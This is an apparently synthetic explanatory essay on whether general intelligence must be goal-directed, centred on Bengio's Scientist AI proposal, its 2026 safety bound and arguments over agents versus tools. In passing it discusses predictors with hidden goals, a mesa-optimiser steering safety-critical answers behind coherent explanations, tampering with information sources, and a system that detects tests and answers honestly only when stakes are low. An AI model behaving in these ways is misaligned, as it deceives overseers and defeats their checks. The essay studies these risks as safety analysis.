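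Accuracy doesn't always determine the answer, though, because a forecast can change the outcome it predicts. Suppose that a forecast of a 10% chance of a mask shortage leaves staff calm, and the chance is then 10%. A forecast of 90% makes them hoard masks, and the chance becomes 90%. Both forecasts would be accurate, so a hidden preference could decide which one the system gives. The 2025 paper suggests asking what would happen if nobody saw the answer.

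*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects that enough intelligence leads trivially to both the ability to act and goal-directedness. This is plausible for the ability to act, because people act on good advice. But it asserts without argument that intelligence leads to goal-directedness, which is the claim in dispute.

### The 2026 safety argument

A predictor designed without goals could still acquire hidden ones in training. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that this is unlikely under certain conditions. Their training data distinguish a claim from the fact that someone made it. For example, "A doctor wrote that the disinfectant is safe" is recorded as an observation, and the predictor assesses "the disinfectant is safe" as a separate statement. This is meant to stop the predictor from imitating the goals and biases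 of the people who wrote its data. Training also never rewards or selects a predictor for what happens after people use its answers.

Their main result limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one likely to cause a specified serious harm even when a safety check screens its outputs:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

Predictors with a similar training loss, a measure of error, form a group. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share. The chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most R times C. If R is one in a trillion and C is 1,000, that limit is one in a billion. If C is a trillion, the limit is 1, which rules nothing out.

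Bengio and Richardson's team expects R to be tiny because the harms in question would require many coordinated underestimates of risk. But rarity before training is not very reassuring by itself. Random networks that can plan a route in Sokoban are presumably very rare too, and training finds them because reward steers it towards them. The argument therefore depends mainly on C, which the team says should be small because training has no signal that favours harmful effects. The theorem assumes this rather than proving it. The team proposes testing the assumption by checking whether the information that guides training, such as gradients, also predicts which of several equally accurate predictors are dangerous.

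Bengio and colleagues accept that an optimiser might arise within the predictor's weights and give coherent explanations while steering safety-critical answers. They argue that it would either show up in those explanations or need a rare pattern of coordinated errors. Training a network to predict people pushes it to represent planning, as Wei Dai's objection to imitation implies, but it is less clear that this training pushes the network to plan for itself.

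The design is still a proposal, and nobody has yet shown that a predictor trained this way would be generally intelligent. The 2026 paper states what the system for labelling claims must achieve but doesn't give a finished algorithm. The podcast host Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio in April 2026, reports that Bengio's organisation LawZero had raised about $35 million, while a model as large as the leading companies' would cost billions.

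### Choosing what to investigate

One objection to Scientist AI is that scientists also have to choose which hypotheses to pursue and which experiments to run, and these choices are themselves goal-directed. The 2025 plan includes a separate generator that proposes experiments, favouring those with a high expected information gain (the expected reduction in uncertainty about which theory is right).

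Suppose the ward's infections are equally likely to come from the water supply or the ventilation. If a test of the water would come back positive 90% of the time if the water is the source and 10% of the time if the ventilation is, its expected information gain is about 0.53 bits. A test that is equally likely to come back positive in both cases has an expected gain of zero. The generator would therefore usually propose testing the water.

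Here the system does select by outcome, because it favours experiments for what they are likely to reveal. The goal "reduce uncertainty about the theories" would predict which experiments it proposes in new situations, so the objection is right about this part of the system. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* warns that the AI might try to tamper with the sources of information gain, and proposes excluding such tampering from the experiments the AI may consider. But this goal applies only to choosing one experiment at a time. It doesn't commit the system to any particular answer, or to gathering information when nobody has asked for an experiment.

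Choosing which hypotheses to examine is different. The world model doesn't have enough computing time to evaluate every hypothesis, so it has to search where good ones seem likely. It is searching for explanations of data it already has, so it can succeed without anything in the ward changing.

The 2026 paper assigns the active work to a scaffold, which is ordinary, inspectable program code that calls the predictor. The scaffold may run searches or consult databases, and any learned part that chooses these tools should count as successful only if it makes the predictions more accurate. The scaffold also uses explicit rules to choose between self-fulfilling forecasts, like those about the masks. *AI Safety* (2026) places the predictor in a wider system of checks. In its example, a scaffold that acts as an agent proposes installing a software patch, and the predictor estimates the likely benefits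 and harms before the system goes ahead.

In his interview with Wiblin, Bengio said that one can produce a policy by using the predictor to estimate how likely an action is to achieve both a user's goal and a safety goal. The result would be an agent whose goals came from outside the predictor, much as they do in a goal-conditioned policy. Whether Scientist AI is a counterexample therefore depends on what a system must do to count as general. If answering any question is enough, the predictor could qualify without goals. If the system must also carry out research and act on the results, only the predictor and scaffold together could qualify, and together they pursue goals.

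### Why people may build agents anyway

Even if general systems without goals are possible, developers may have little reason to prefer them. Shah expected people to build goal-directed AI by default because they want help achieving their own goals, and because goal-directed systems find methods people would not have thought of. These reasons require only that a person and an AI system together pursue a goal. But if the system is much more intelligent than the person, letting it make most of the decisions will usually be more efficient.

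The writer gwern has argued that agents will outcompete tools, which only give advice. A company whose AI acts directly can move faster than one that has to wait for a person to read the AI's recommendation and act on it. Wei Dai similarly thought that goal-directed agents provide economic efficiency "for free", while the designers of alternatives have to achieve both efficiency and safety. Competition might push those alternatives towards goal-directedness. Bengio acknowledged to Wiblin that the world is demanding and building agents.

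Shah answered that a system with some chance of causing a catastrophe is less efficient than it looks. If an agent earns $10 million a year more than a tool but has a 1% chance each year of causing $2 billion of damage, the expected damage is $20 million a year, so the tool is the better choice. But a company that expected to pay for only a tenth of the damage would still choose the agent. Shah hoped that developers could be persuaded of the risk, but recognised that they might underestimate it or be racing each other.

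These arguments concern what people will choose to build. If an agent does a job for 10% less than a tool, every company may buy the agent, but the tool could still do the job. Agents would be necessary only if no amount of extra time, money or computation let a system without goals match them. A commenter in the discussion of Scientist AI raised the possibility that less agentic methods might need more computation to reach a given ability, such as curing cancer, and that the extra computation might itself make the system more agentic. The commenter suspected that the overall effect depends on which ability is needed, and left open whether anyone could work it out without experiments.

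### What a working counterexample would have to do

A convincing counterexample to the claim that general intelligence must be goal-directed would have to solve unfamiliar problems in many fields about as well as people do, and the ability would have to belong to the system itself. If a skilled researcher chooses every question, the researcher may be doing the planning. To test this, experimenters could replace the researcher with a simple program that passes on requests and carries out the answers. They could also put a much weaker predictor into the same scaffold. If performance hardly fell, most of the ability would be in the scaffold.

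The system would then have to plan equally well for opposite requests, such as filling a reservoir and later draining it, and its first plan should contain nothing that hinders the second. When it has no request, it should do nothing to bring about future ones. Its factual estimates should also stay the same when experimenters change what people will do with them, as the estimate of the disinfectant's risk should under different rules for adopting it. These tests would have to include cases in which a biased answer could achieve something important, because a system with a hidden goal might answer honestly when little is at stake.

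To show that a system has no goals of its own, researchers would need to look inside it for a ranking of outcomes that persists from one request to the next, and check by intervention whether any such ranking affects its answers. Good behaviour in tests would not be enough, since the system might recognise the tests. A generally intelligent system that passed these checks would show that general intelligence doesn't require goals that are stable across tasks, though it might still plan towards whatever each request specified. Refuting the weaker claim that general intelligence requires goals within a task would take a system that solves long, unfamiliar problems without any part of it steering towards a result.
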